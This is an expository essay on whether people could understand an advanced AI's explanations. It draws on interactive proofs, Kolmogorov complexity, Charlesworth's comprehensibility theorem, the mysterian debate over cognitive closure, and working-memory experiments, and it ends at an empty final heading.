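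A small sum illustrates the main trick. Let f(x, y) be 2x + 3xy + 1. Merlin claims that if x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of f add up to 11. Arthur asks him for f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) as a formula in x, and Merlin answers 7x + 2. Arthur tries 0 and 1 for x and gets 2 and 9, which add up to 11 as claimed. He then picks a number at random, say 5, for which Merlin's formula gives 37. He works out f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) for himself and gets 11 + 26, which is also 37.

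If Merlin had claimed that the total was 12, he would have needed a false formula to match, such as 8x + 2. The graphs of 8x + 2 and 7x + 2 are different straight lines, which can cross only once, so a random choice of x would almost always expose the lie. At x = 5, for example, the false formula gives 42 instead of 37.

Arthur could easily have added up four numbers himself. With 100 variables, there would be about 10³⁰ numbers to add, but he would need only about 100 rounds of questions, one for each variable. In 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE.

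An AGI wouldn't have Merlin's unlimited power, so it could play his part only for problems it could solve. For those problems, these theorems are encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on its answers, and proposals for debates between AI models draw on similar ideas. The theorems are much less useful to someone who wants to understand the answers, because Arthur could learn many truths about graphs and Hex by questioning Merlin without getting an explanation of any of them.

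### Strings that have no short explanation

Merlin may have had a good explanation that he didn't share, but in other cases no short explanation exists. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, however long the program takes to run. The first billion binary digits of π have low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

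We can prove this by counting. There are eight strings of three bits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so we can't give each of the eight its own shorter description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To shorten one by more than 20 bits, we need a program of at most n − 21 bits, and there are only 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ − 1 of those. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2²⁰ (about a million) can be shortened by more than 20 bits. A string is *incompressible* if it has no description shorter than itself.

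The argument makes no assumption about who writes the programs, so it applies to an AGI as much as to us. An AGI could invent a programming language in which a particular string had a very short program, but it would have to store the string in the language's definition. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for a string differ in length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other.

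If an AGI's program and starting data have short descriptions, anything it computes has a fairly short description too, because the output can be specified by giving the program, the data and which output to take. The complexity of an output with no short description must therefore come from the AGI's program, its data, or some source of chance.

An AGI could still have an advantage over people because of its memory. If the right treatment for a disease depended on 10,000 unrelated facts about the patient's cells, the theorem would rule out a short explanation for both a doctor and an AGI. But the AGI could hold the long explanation in memory and use it, while the doctor would have to look up the facts.

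A person who can't find a short explanation usually can't tell whether there is one. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin also proved that for any consistent system of axioms, there is a limit such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above it. Otherwise, a short program could search for the first string that provably needed more than a billion bits to describe and print it, so the string would have a short description after all. Some strings are pseudorandom, meaning that a short rule produces them but they pass every feasible test for randomness. So when people find no pattern in an AGI's output, there may be none, or they may have missed it.

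### Processes that have no shortcut

A short explanation can also be of little use for prediction. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many simple processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. His best-known example, rule 30, starts with a single black cell in a row of white ones and produces each new row from the one before. A cell turns black if its left neighbour was black and both it and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The colours in the column below the first black cell look as random as a series of coin tosses.

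People can understand rule 30 in a minute, and we can say exactly why each cell has the colour it does. But to find the colour of the middle cell in the trillionth row, we seem to have to compute the rows above it. If Wolfram is right, an AGI would have to do the same. It would finish sooner and could tell us the colour, but it would have no deeper explanation than the rule itself.

Wolfram relied heavily on looking at the patterns and failing to find shortcuts. He had no proof that rule 30 is irreducible, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling a version of the question. Complexity theory has a related theorem, the Time Hierarchy Theorem, which Aaronson credits to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. It implies that a computer can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in about n². If a shortcut always existed, a program could use it to predict its own output and then print something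 else. Some computations therefore have no big shortcut, but the theorem doesn't show whether rule 30 or the weather is among them.

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld made a different criticism in 2004. They grouped the cells of systems like Wolfram's into blocks and kept only some of the information about each block. The blocks often followed a simpler rule, and sometimes their behavior was easy to predict. This worked even for a system that is a universal computer, whose detailed behavior is as unpredictable as any system's. Similarly, we can predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. People who couldn't follow every step of an AGI's calculation might still understand it in outline, if it had a useful outline.

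### Arguments that people could never understand an advanced AI

None of these theorems is specifically about humans. But the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses several arguments to claim that some decisions of a superintelligent AI would have no completely accurate explanation that any human could understand.

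One argument is about compression. A bank's AI might use a hundred facts about each applicant to decide who gets a mortgage. An explanation that lists every fact and every weight in the network is just a copy of the model. If the explanation mentions only the two most important facts, it is inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the result. A good explanation therefore has to be shorter than the full model without losing anything relevant, and the counting argument implies that some data can't be shortened this way.

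The counting argument is sound, but it doesn't prove that any particular decision is incompressible. Requiring complete accuracy also rules out most of the explanations that people value, including the usual account of why a gas exerts pressure. Many mortgage decisions would have been the same if most of the hundred facts had been different, and saying so would be a short, true explanation. Yampolskiy accepts that another AI asking for an explanation would be in the same position as a human, so the limit, if there is one, applies to every reasoner.

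Yampolskiy also compares people to weaker classes of automata, or abstract machines, and superintelligent AIs to stronger ones. The weakest are finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, like the one that counted brackets with three bits. Machines with an unlimited stack of notes can match any number of brackets but fail at other tasks, and Turing machines can do more than either.

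But any real AI would be a finite-state machine too. If we assume it has as much memory as it needs, we should assume the same for a person with paper, and then both belong to the same class. Yampolskiy concedes most of this. He writes that people would belong to the same class in theory, if they had infinite time, and that a superintelligence would only *seem* to have unlimited memory.

That leaves a difference in quantity, which he illustrates with a machine that can hold a trillion items in memory at once, when people can hold about seven. This is a real limit on humans in particular, but it isn't a theorem about understanding. Someone checking a tour of a million cities needs to remember only the running total and their place on the list, and someone checking a formal proof needs only a few lines at a time. Whether people can *grasp* a large explanation in such small pieces depends on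 the explanation and on how human memory works, and experiments would have to settle that.

Yampolskiy applies the pigeonhole principle, which Aaronson also used, to minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and some possible minds have many more. He concludes that we can never fully understand those minds because we don't have enough states to match all of theirs.

This would follow if understanding something required a separate state of mind for each of its states. But a mileage counter with a quadrillion wheels, each with ten digits, would probably have more possible states than a human brain, and a child could understand it because each wheel follows the same rule: when it passes 9, the next wheel moves on by one. Whether a smaller mind can understand a larger one depends on whether the larger one has a description that fits in the smaller. If understanding did require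 a separate state for each state, no AI could fully understand one much larger than itself either, and Yampolskiy himself says that the property "holds for all minds".

Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, if a system of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, some true statements can't be proved from it. Yampolskiy treats an AI's decisions as mathematical conjectures and its explanations as proofs, so some correct decisions would have no explanation. He admits that translating decisions into conjectures may not preserve their meaning. Even if it did, an AI that used the same axioms as people would have no proof either. It might decide correctly, but only by guessing or relying on experience. People and machines do differ when a proof exists but is too long for any person to read, a case Yampolskiy also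 mentions, and there the obstacles are again time and memory.

His most direct claim about people is that any concept requiring an IQ above about 250 would be beyond us, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests mostly rank people against one another, and a ranking doesn't measure how much intelligence a concept requires. He also compares explaining things to humans with telling a young child where babies come from, but the child usually grows up to understand the full answer.

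### Understanding software that simulates you

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by Arthur Charlesworth about the *halting problem*, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Some cases involve very deep questions. Charlesworth (2014) points out in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* that a program of under two dozen lines could search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it found one. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it would never stop.

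Gödel and others tried to use his incompleteness theorem to find a limit on human minds. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, explains why this doesn't work. Gödel's theorem applies only to perfectly consistent reasoners. In a standard logical system, a single contradiction lets us prove every statement, including 0 = 1. People contradict themselves all the time, and even good mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and nobody found the flaw until 1890.

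So Charlesworth set out to prove something about reasoners who can be wrong. His Comprehensibility Theorem involves an agent, a piece of software that tries to answer halting questions, and a system of axioms in which the agent writes its proofs. The agent can be a person, a machine, or a team of both, and it can make any number of mistakes about other matters. The axioms have to include ordinary arithmetic and certain true statements about software of this kind, and they must not prove anything false about arithmetic. The agent also has to be able to do the following:

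- For every program, prove whether or not the software answers the halting question about it wrongly.
- Prove what the software's answer is, whenever it gives one and the axioms allow a proof.
- Prove that the software's answers are always attempts to settle the halting question it has received.
- Take up to three more simple logical steps from these results.

Under the theorem, any agent that can do all this can also prove that the software lacks the agent's ability to solve halting problems.

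The proof uses a program that runs the software to determine whether the program itself will halt. If the software answers yes, the program runs forever, and if it answers no, the program halts, so either answer is wrong. If the software never answers, the program waits forever and so doesn't halt. An agent that understands the software can prove which of these cases occurs and so give the right answer, which the software can't do.

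Now suppose the software perfectly simulates the agent. The software would have exactly the agent's abilities, yet the agent could prove that it didn't, which is impossible. So no agent can understand, in the theorem's sense, an accurate simulation of itself. To conclude that no agent can fully understand itself, Charlesworth also needs an assumption he takes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, that to understand something fully, we must be able to reason about a program that simulates it. He doesn't take a side on whether the assumption is true.

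The theorem also uses a very demanding definition of understanding. In the ordinary sense, we completely understand a program that answers "it halts" to every question. But to prove whether each of its answers was wrong, we would have to solve the halting problem for every program, which no computer can do. An AGI would fail this test too, so failing it is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand a program.

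Charlesworth later proved a related result that assumes nothing about the agent's ability to reason. For any agent, either no computer can accurately simulate its answers, or there is a specific halting question the agent can't answer correctly. In the second case, we can construct the question from the simulation. An everyday version is to ask Alice, "Will Alice's answer to this question be no?" Whether she says yes or no, she will be wrong. Bob can answer correctly after seeing what she does.

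Charlesworth calls this a blind spot, and it is very narrow. It depends on how someone asks the question, since an agent that can't choose the right answer to the halting question might still say "true" if shown the correct statement. The theorem applies to individuals, teams and AI systems. It implies that a group of people couldn't fully master software that simulated them. Charlesworth remarks that it might not be surprising if they couldn't understand a superior AI either, but his theorem doesn't prove that they couldn't.

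Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. That may be true of complete explanations, but someone else might be able to supply what was missing. An AGI running on an ordinary computer would have a blind spot of this kind, and a person who watched it try to answer the question might be able to see what it got wrong.

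## The argument that evolved minds have fixed blind spots

Charlesworth's blind spot affects every reasoner, including AGIs. Some philosophers think humans also have blind spots specific to them, because the human brain is an evolved organ with a particular structure. If they are right, unlimited memory and time wouldn't let us overcome those blind spots. The philosopher Owen Flanagan nicknamed these philosophers the "new mysterians".

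### Rats in a prime-number maze

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, the linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) says that no amount of training would get a rat through a maze that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) and a left turn everywhere else, because rats don't have the concept of a prime. A rat that memorised the first ten turns would still have to guess the eleventh.

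Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they aren't. What counts as a mystery depends on the organism. Prime numbers are a mystery for rats but not for us, while ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, if at all. Chomsky considers it a truism that some things are mysteries for humans too. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also stop us from growing wings, and he sees no reason to think the genes that build our minds are different. He adds that we should be grateful for genetic limits, since an organism without them would be a shapeless blob.

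*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reports a more specifically evolutionary argument from Pinker. Natural selection favours solving immediate problems with few resources. If our ancestors could raise children without understanding the universe, a brain able to understand it would have been a waste of energy. Other philosophers argue that the world must be intelligible to us because our ancestors had to understand it to survive, but this seems to cover only the parts of the world that mattered to them, such as animals and tools, and not electrons.

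Boudry and colleagues reply to the pessimists with a story about alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens noticed that humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists have successful theories of both. So we can't reliably infer a brain's limits from what it evolved to do. The story doesn't show that we have no limits, though, because any subjects that people can't grasp at all wouldn't appear in a list of our past successes.

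The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that every mind has some built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be thoughts that we aren't equipped to think. He called this *epistemic boundedness* and considered the idea of an unbounded mind incoherent. His argument doesn't depend on evolution and applies equally to an AGI, which would have a structure of its own. For an AGI to understand something that people never could, its limits would have to extend beyond ours in some area.

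Having a definite structure doesn't guarantee that a mind has blind spots another mind could lack. A universal computer has a definite structure, yet no other computer can compute the functions it can't. Boudry and colleagues suggest that animals may be like adding machines and people like universal computers, which developed from devices like adding machines but can do far more. This is close to Deutsch's view of people, but it is an analogy rather than evidence.

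Chomsky discusses Deutsch's book and objects that "infinite" doesn't mean "limitless". English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. A mind could likewise go on producing better explanations forever without ever producing one of a certain kind. His logic is right, but the example can also be used against him, because translators can express in English nearly everything that people say in Greek. He and Deutsch disagree about whether an explanation that came naturally to some other mind would always have a human translation.

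Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, thought the comparison with animals was misleading. He accepted that spiders can't think about fishing and that birds can't think about democracy. But a rat in the maze can't even understand the question about primes, while people have language and can ask what consciousness is. Dennett thought this difference was enough to reverse the burden of proof. He also pointed out that, on Chomsky's and Fodor's own view of language, people can in principle understand any grammatical sentence, and asked why we couldn't then understand a book that explained consciousness in short English sentences.

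One answer is that a reader can follow every sentence of an explanation without comprehending the whole, as some readers do with Euclid's proof. Another is that the book might use words for concepts its readers couldn't acquire. Dennett's point about questions also leaves out anything we can't ask about. If human mysteries are like those of rats, nobody has noticed them, so consciousness, which people often ask about, is a poor example.

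### People who never grow past nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel compares us with other people instead of animals. He imagines a world where everyone has a permanent mental age of nine. General relativity would still be true there, but nobody could understand it. An inhabitant who suspected that some truths were beyond them all would be right, even if others dismissed the idea as meaningless. Nagel suggests that there could likewise be beings who understand truths that we can't.

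This comparison avoids part of Dennett's objection, because nine-year-olds have language and ask plenty of questions. The comparison also makes it hard to deny that reality *could* include things we can't conceive of. Even Demircioğlu (2016), in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, accepts this. If the world doesn't depend on our ability to think about it, nothing guarantees that we can think about all of it. But he points out that we need a further reason to believe that there actually are things we can't conceive of.

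It is also not obvious that the people in Nagel's example lack the capacity for certain concepts. Real nine-year-olds gain knowledge and better working memory as they grow up, and they can come to understand relativity. If the permanent nine-year-olds lack only that knowledge and working memory, Deutsch can say that they are short of software and memory, and that technology could make up for both.

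### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Colin McGinn went further than Nagel by naming something he thought people could never understand: how grey matter produces experiences such as seeing yellow. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to grasp that property or theory.

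He illustrates this with the kind of mind that the philosopher David Hume thought we had, in which every idea is a copy of something perceived. A mind like that could notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and could wonder why. But the explanation involves molecules, which it can't perceive and therefore can't conceive of. It could understand the question and would never find the answer, however long it spent looking. McGinn argues that we are in the same position with consciousness:

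1. Brain states cause conscious states, and they don't do it by a miracle. So the brain has some natural property, P, that explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People could look for P either by introspection or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection reveals our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and analysing our ordinary concepts of experience doesn't reveal this either.
4. We study the brain with our senses, which present things as having spatial properties, such as shape and position. No spatial property could make it intelligible that the brain is conscious, so we can't perceive P.
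5. Scientists also infer things they can't perceive, but they do so to explain what they observe. Everything we observe in the brain has a purely physical explanation that doesn't require P, so we would never infer P.
6. Since there are no other routes, people can't form the concept of P or understand the theory that uses it.

McGinn suspects that the missing theory of consciousness is simpler than many theories we already understand, because consciousness appeared early in evolution, long before language. He also says that a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't help us find it. Our descendants could have much bigger frontal lobes and would still be stumped if they formed their concepts of the brain and consciousness from perception and introspection. This limit has nothing to do with memory or speed, so McGinn's view directly contradicts Deutsch's.

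McGinn's argument would also apply to an AGI that formed its concepts in the same ways we do. He calls a problem *relatively* closed if some possible minds could solve it and *absolutely* closed if none could, and he leaves open which kind the mind-body problem is. He can just about imagine a mind that thinks about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, but he says it would be very different from ours.

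McGinn also argues that even if we could explain our own consciousness, we couldn't explain consciousness in general. A general theory would have to explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. He thinks nobody could understand that theory without grasping what the experience is like, and that we can't grasp this because we have never had an experience of that kind. Someone could doubt that understanding the theory requires knowing what the experience is like and still accept McGinn's main argument.

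### Objections to McGinn's steps

Demircioğlu objects that step 4 undermines step 1. McGinn wants P to be natural, but his argument implies that P isn't spatial. Descartes also thought that nothing spatial could account for the mind, which is why philosophers, including McGinn, don't count his theory as naturalistic. Demircioğlu adds that it is hard to see how a non-spatial property could have enough in common with the rest of the brain to explain anything about it. McGinn could say that a property is natural if it obeys laws of nature, whether or not it is spatial. He would then have to explain how his view differs from a version of Descartes's theory in which the non-spatial mind obeys laws of nature.

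There is also a gap between steps 3 and 5, which cover introspection and brain science separately. A scientist who scans people's brains while they describe their experiences can try to explain why a given experience accompanies a given pattern of brain activity. Neither source alone would give her this pairing to explain, and P is what would explain it. McGinn himself accepts that we can recognise a connection between things we know about through different faculties, so he needs a further reason why we couldn't infer P from both kinds of evidence together. Nobody knows what such a property would be like, but people are often in that position before somebody thinks of a new theory.

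The history of chemistry shows the risk of arguing from the concepts we have now. Chomsky recalls Bertrand Russell writing in 1927 that chemical laws couldn't yet be reduced to physical ones. They could never have been reduced to the physics that eminent scientists had in mind. Quantum theory changed physics radically, and the new physics fitted a chemistry that had hardly changed. Chomsky thinks brain science may need a similar upheaval before it can explain the mind, although he also believes that some mysteries are permanent.

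McGinn's reviewers disagreed about how much computers help. Dennett's *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991) argued that computer simulations had greatly enlarged the range of models scientists could investigate, so what one philosopher finds unimaginable is a poor guide to what science can do. Fodor was more sympathetic to McGinn in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review for the London Review of Books. He agreed that computers had given us a breathtaking insight into how a mechanism could be rational, but he thought that the better we understand this, the less we see how the brain's rationality is connected to its consciousness. Both could be right, since computers could help us think of many new theories but not the one needed to explain consciousness.

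In a 1993 book, McGinn proposed a general reason why some problems are closed to human minds. He suggested that people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws that govern how these combine, and that conscious states aren't combinations of brain parts in this sense. Boudry and colleagues call this speculative and say it has little to do with current cognitive science. The proposal is still specific enough to criticise. Physicists already work with entangled particles, where a full description of each particle on its own leaves out facts about the pair, so people can cope with some departures from the pattern McGinn describes.

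### Finding a theory strange and being unable to state it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) make a more general criticism in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They distinguish *representational closure*, where people can never produce the true theory of something, from *psychological closure*, where people can never grasp it intuitively, even if they have it written down. They think McGinn claims the first but gives evidence only for the second, because he keeps returning to how baffled we feel. Bafflement is a poor test of a theory, since quantum mechanics is notoriously hard to grasp but makes extremely accurate predictions, while Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the Earth is easy to grasp but false.

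The criticism fits step 4 well, because McGinn supports that step by asking readers to imagine a perceptible property that would remove the mystery and predicting that they will fail. It fits step 5 less well, because that step concerns which concepts scientists could ever have reason to introduce. McGinn also considered a version of the objection in 1989, when he asked whether we would still be mystified if God gave us P. He thought we wouldn't be. In his view, we are baffled because we lack the concept, so our position isn't well described as having a theory we could never make sense of.

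People can reason mathematically about objects without picturing them. A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. If we drag a square at right angles to itself to make a cube, we get two copies of the square's 4 edges plus a new edge traced out by each of its 4 corners, for a total of 12. Dragging the cube in a fourth direction gives two copies of its 12 edges plus one for each of its 8 corners, so a tesseract has 32. Someone who can follow this or work out that the five-dimensional version has 80 edges comprehends the result in the strict sense, without needing to visualise the fourth direction.

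But psychological closure could still matter a great deal to anyone trying to comprehend an AGI's results. Vlerick and Boudry dismiss it as irrelevant because they are asking whether science can find true theories. Suppose an AGI gave people a true theory, and they could use its equations to make predictions but could never see why the equations worked or when to apply them to something new. On Vlerick and Boudry's account, the subject wouldn't be closed to these people, even though they would have failed to comprehend it in the strict sense.

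Chomsky thinks something like this has already happened. Scientists from Galileo onwards believed that we understand the world only if we can describe it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton called "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. Later physicists got used to the idea. In Chomsky's view, they quietly gave up on making the world itself intelligible and settled for theories they could understand.

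A physicist who uses Newton's law of gravity to explain the tides, and then works out the tides on another planet, surely comprehends something about tides. She can't use that law to explain why masses attract one another. Newton was right that his theory left this unexplained, but part of it was not a permanent mystery. Einstein's theory that matter curves space-time later explained that part, though not with the kind of mechanism Newton's contemporaries wanted.

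### Ideas we can't form and ideas we can't afford

Participants in the debate also conflate two kinds of blind spot: ideas a mind can't encode at all, and ideas it could encode only with an impractical amount of work. If McGinn is right, the concept of a molecule is of the first kind for a Humean mind, which can't form it by combining copies of its perceptions. Recognising a face can illustrate the second kind. Most of us recognise a friend in a photograph instantly. A list of the brightness of each of the photograph's million dots would give us the same information, and we could in principle work out whose face it was by arithmetic, but it might take years. Another mind, no larger than ours but built differently, might find the list as easy to use as the photograph.

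With the second kind of blind spot, a translation between the two minds exists but may be too long to learn or too slow to use. Likewise, the translator between two programming languages doesn't, mathematically, have to be short. So even if universality ruled out the first kind of blind spot, it would leave the second. Deutsch would correctly count the second kind as a shortage of memory and speed. A student who failed after 40 years of trying might not be able to tell which kind she had run into.

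The best reply to the second kind is that people can extend their thinking with instruments and models. Boudry and colleagues point out that X-ray film and Geiger counters convert things we can't sense into things we can, much as a computer could turn the list of brightnesses back into a photograph. Mathematical models let climate scientists study a system that nobody could follow in their head. Psychologists have measured how much training and aids help with some tasks, but those measurements have little bearing on concepts that a mind can't form at all.

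For those, Boudry and colleagues rely more on mathematics and metaphor. Newton explained how one body can orbit another by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop. Ernest Rutherford later used the orbits of the planets to describe the atom. Rutherford's picture was wrong in important ways, but physics students still learn it first, then learn where it fails and replace it with better ones. Eventually they develop intuitions about quantum mechanics, and experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before working out why.

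Since people can combine these aids and base new metaphors on old ones, Boudry and colleagues see no point at which the process has to stop. They conclude that a mysterian must show that no possible combination of aids, including ones nobody has invented yet, would bring us closer to solving a problem. They expect that if people ever reach a limit, progress will slow gradually, as each advance takes more effort than the last, rather than stop abruptly.

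This argument is persuasive about the second kind of blind spot but weaker on the first, where Chomsky's point about infinity applies. A process that never stops needn't reach everything, since a Humean mind could combine its ideas forever without reaching the concept of a molecule. The absence of an absolute limit would also make little practical difference if understanding one of an AGI's theories took a thousand experts a thousand years.

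Boudry and colleagues also count what a group understands collectively. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle detected in 2012, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community does. The members of a community can explain a result and apply it to new cases by consulting one another, as long as each part makes sense to somebody. Consulting one another wouldn't help with a concept that no member could form, such as the alien concepts that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe.

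### Showing a limit from the inside

Boudry and colleagues accuse the mysterians of false modesty. To show that people will never understand consciousness, McGinn would need to know a lot about consciousness, the human mind, and the mismatch between them, but on his own view he can't know that much about consciousness. They quote Dennett's similar remark that anyone who states a supposedly unanswerable question has already "raise[d] a topic of investigation".

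Part of this has an answer. We can refer to something without grasping it, as McGinn does when he uses "P" for whatever property explains consciousness, and as a person born blind does when talking about colours. We can even prove that a limit exists without being able to identify anything beyond it. For example, we know that most long strings have no short description, but Chaitin's theorem limits what we can prove about any particular one. Similarly, we might have good reason to believe that some truths are beyond us without being able to show that any particular truth is. But McGinn does claim to show this about a particular truth. In step 4 he needs to know that no spatial property could explain consciousness, and it is hard to see how he could be sure of that without knowing what would explain it.

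Chomsky sees no contradiction in people investigating their own limits, and he suggests doing experiments and studying what the early scientists found inconceivable. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* mentions experiments by Moro, a linguist, on languages that are impossible for the human brain. An impossible language might have a rule that the word for "not" always comes fourth in a sentence, whatever the sentence means. Even if the part of the mind that learns languages can't handle such a rule, anybody can understand it and follow it by counting. An experiment that finds a limit in one mental faculty therefore doesn't establish a limit on the whole mind.

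McGinn's side has continued to defend at least the possibility of closure. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel criticised one of the arguments that human closure is possible and argued directly against mysterianism. Demircioğlu (2017), in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, replied that neither criticism was convincing, although he had rejected McGinn's own case for closure a year earlier. McGinn predicted that many readers would find his thesis incredible, and said it would seem hard to believe even if it were true. He may be right, but the thesis would also seem hard to believe if it were false, so their disbelief would not support it.

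Each side says the other has the burden of proof. Chomsky thinks anyone who denies human limits is treating people as an exception to biology, and McGinn says the idea that our minds can solve every problem we can state is a substantive claim. Boudry and colleagues want the mysterians to rule out every possible aid to understanding. Asking for proof of the modest claim that people *may* have blind spots would be unreasonable, and Boudry and colleagues themselves accept that some theories may never be fully comprehended.

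It is much harder to prove that humans can never solve a particular problem, and McGinn hasn't done so. Deutsch's claim that humans can solve every problem is just as hard to prove, because a long record of solved problems can't establish that the rest can be solved.

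## Experiments on how much people can hold in mind

Psychologists can measure how many things a person can keep in mind, how many of them the person can relate to one another, and how fast the person takes in information. They can't directly test whether a concept is one that no human could understand. Deutsch would count all three measured limits as limits of memory and speed, but they still affect what people can comprehend.

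### Seven symbols, or about four chunks

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller noted that people who hear a list of unrelated digits, letters or words can usually repeat about seven of them. He also discussed experiments in which people identified tones or brightness levels by labels they had learned. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports an average capacity of about 2.5 bits in such studies. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 2.5 bits is enough to distinguish about six tones.

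Miller thought the two numbers were similar only by coincidence. The limit on judging tones is measured in bits, while the limit on remembering lists is measured in *chunks*, groups of symbols that a person treats as one item. For example, the letters B, B, C, N, H, S are two chunks for someone who recognizes BBC and NHS as Britain's broadcaster and health service, but six for someone who doesn't.

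Later researchers found that seven was too high, because people remember more by silently repeating a list and grouping its items. In 1997, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel made repeating and grouping harder by flashing coloured squares for a tenth of a second. About a second later they showed the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed, and asked whether anything was different. People were almost perfect with up to three squares and got worse as the number rose to twelve. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Nelson Cowan writes that the central memory store of young adults is limited to three to five meaningful items. Researchers still disagree about whether the mind has a fixed number of slots or one resource that it spreads more thinly over more items.

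Cowan's limit of four chunks restricts how many parts of an explanation someone can consider together, but not how much each part contains. A chunk can be as simple as a red square or as complicated as a theorem.

### Relating several variables at once

Counting items leaves out how they are connected. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process. "Ann is taller than Bob" relates two things, "2 + 3 = 5" relates three, and "6 is to 3 as 8 is to 4" relates four.

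Statistical interactions are a good way to test how much people can hold in mind. Suppose that fertiliser adds 4 kg of tomatoes per plant in sunny beds and 1 kg in shady ones, a difference of 3 kg. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. On clay soil the figures might be 2 kg and 1 kg, a difference of only 1 kg. The interaction is now three-way, and to describe it we have to say both that fertiliser helps more in sun than in shade and that this difference is smaller on clay. If the size of that reduction depends on the variety of tomato, the interaction is four-way, and if that dependence changes with watering, it is five-way.

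In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and three colleagues asked 30 academics to complete sentences describing interactions shown in graphs. The researchers chose this task because it is hard to split into easier ones. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that people can handle about four variables at most.

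The University of Queensland (2005) reported that participants' confidence fell along with their accuracy, so they knew they were struggling. Halford's team warned that an overloaded worker might simplify a task by leaving out some of the variables. Someone who did this with an AGI's explanation could end up with an account that was easy to follow but wrong. However, the experiment was small, and the participants could not practise on one set of variables for weeks, as a scientist would.

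### Rules that are hard to learn

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Jacob Feldman, 2000) studied what makes one concept harder to learn than another. Its 215 participants learned to recognise invented species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four ways, such as whether the nucleus was large or small, dark or light, round or square. For each species, a computer showed every possible amoeba, with the members in the top half of the screen and the rest in the bottom half. If the species had four members, the display lasted 20 seconds. Then the amoebas appeared one by one in random order, and the participant had to say whether each belonged to the species.

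Feldman measured the complexity of a rule by writing it as briefly as possible with "and", "or" and "not" and counting how many times it mentions a feature. Here are three rules that each pick out four of eight amoebas:

| Species | Length |
|---|---|
| The dark ones | 1 |
| The ones that are large and dark, or small and light | 4 |
| The ones with exactly none or two of these features: large, dark, square | 10 |

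Across 41 types of rule, people did worse as the length increased and better when the species was the smaller of the two groups on the screen. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in the results. Feldman concluded that the difficulty of a concept mostly reflects its mathematical complexity rather than a bias peculiar to humans. If that were true in general, the concepts people found hardest would tend to be hard for an AGI too, which would support Deutsch's view.

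But the result is less clear-cut than it first appeared. Finding the shortest version of a rule is computationally hard, so Feldman used approximate methods. In 2006, Ronaldo Vigo showed that some of the rules could be shortened further. For example, Feldman gave a length of 6 to a type of rule that we can write as "light and small, or dark and round", which has a length of 4. The second rule in the table has the same length, but people find it easier to learn.

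The length of a rule also depends on which words we allow. If we allow "even", the rule for the last species in the table becomes "the ones with an even number of these features", which anybody can apply by counting. A rule that looks very complex without the right concept can be easy for a learner who already has it. An AGI's concepts might be short in its vocabulary but long in ours, so we can't use Feldman's result to settle whether they would be hard for us.

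In the commentary *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the finding important but asked how far it would extend beyond this restricted domain. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) found a similar link between description length and difficulty for a wide range of two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones. These categories are still much simpler than most concepts in a science textbook.

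### Ten bits per second

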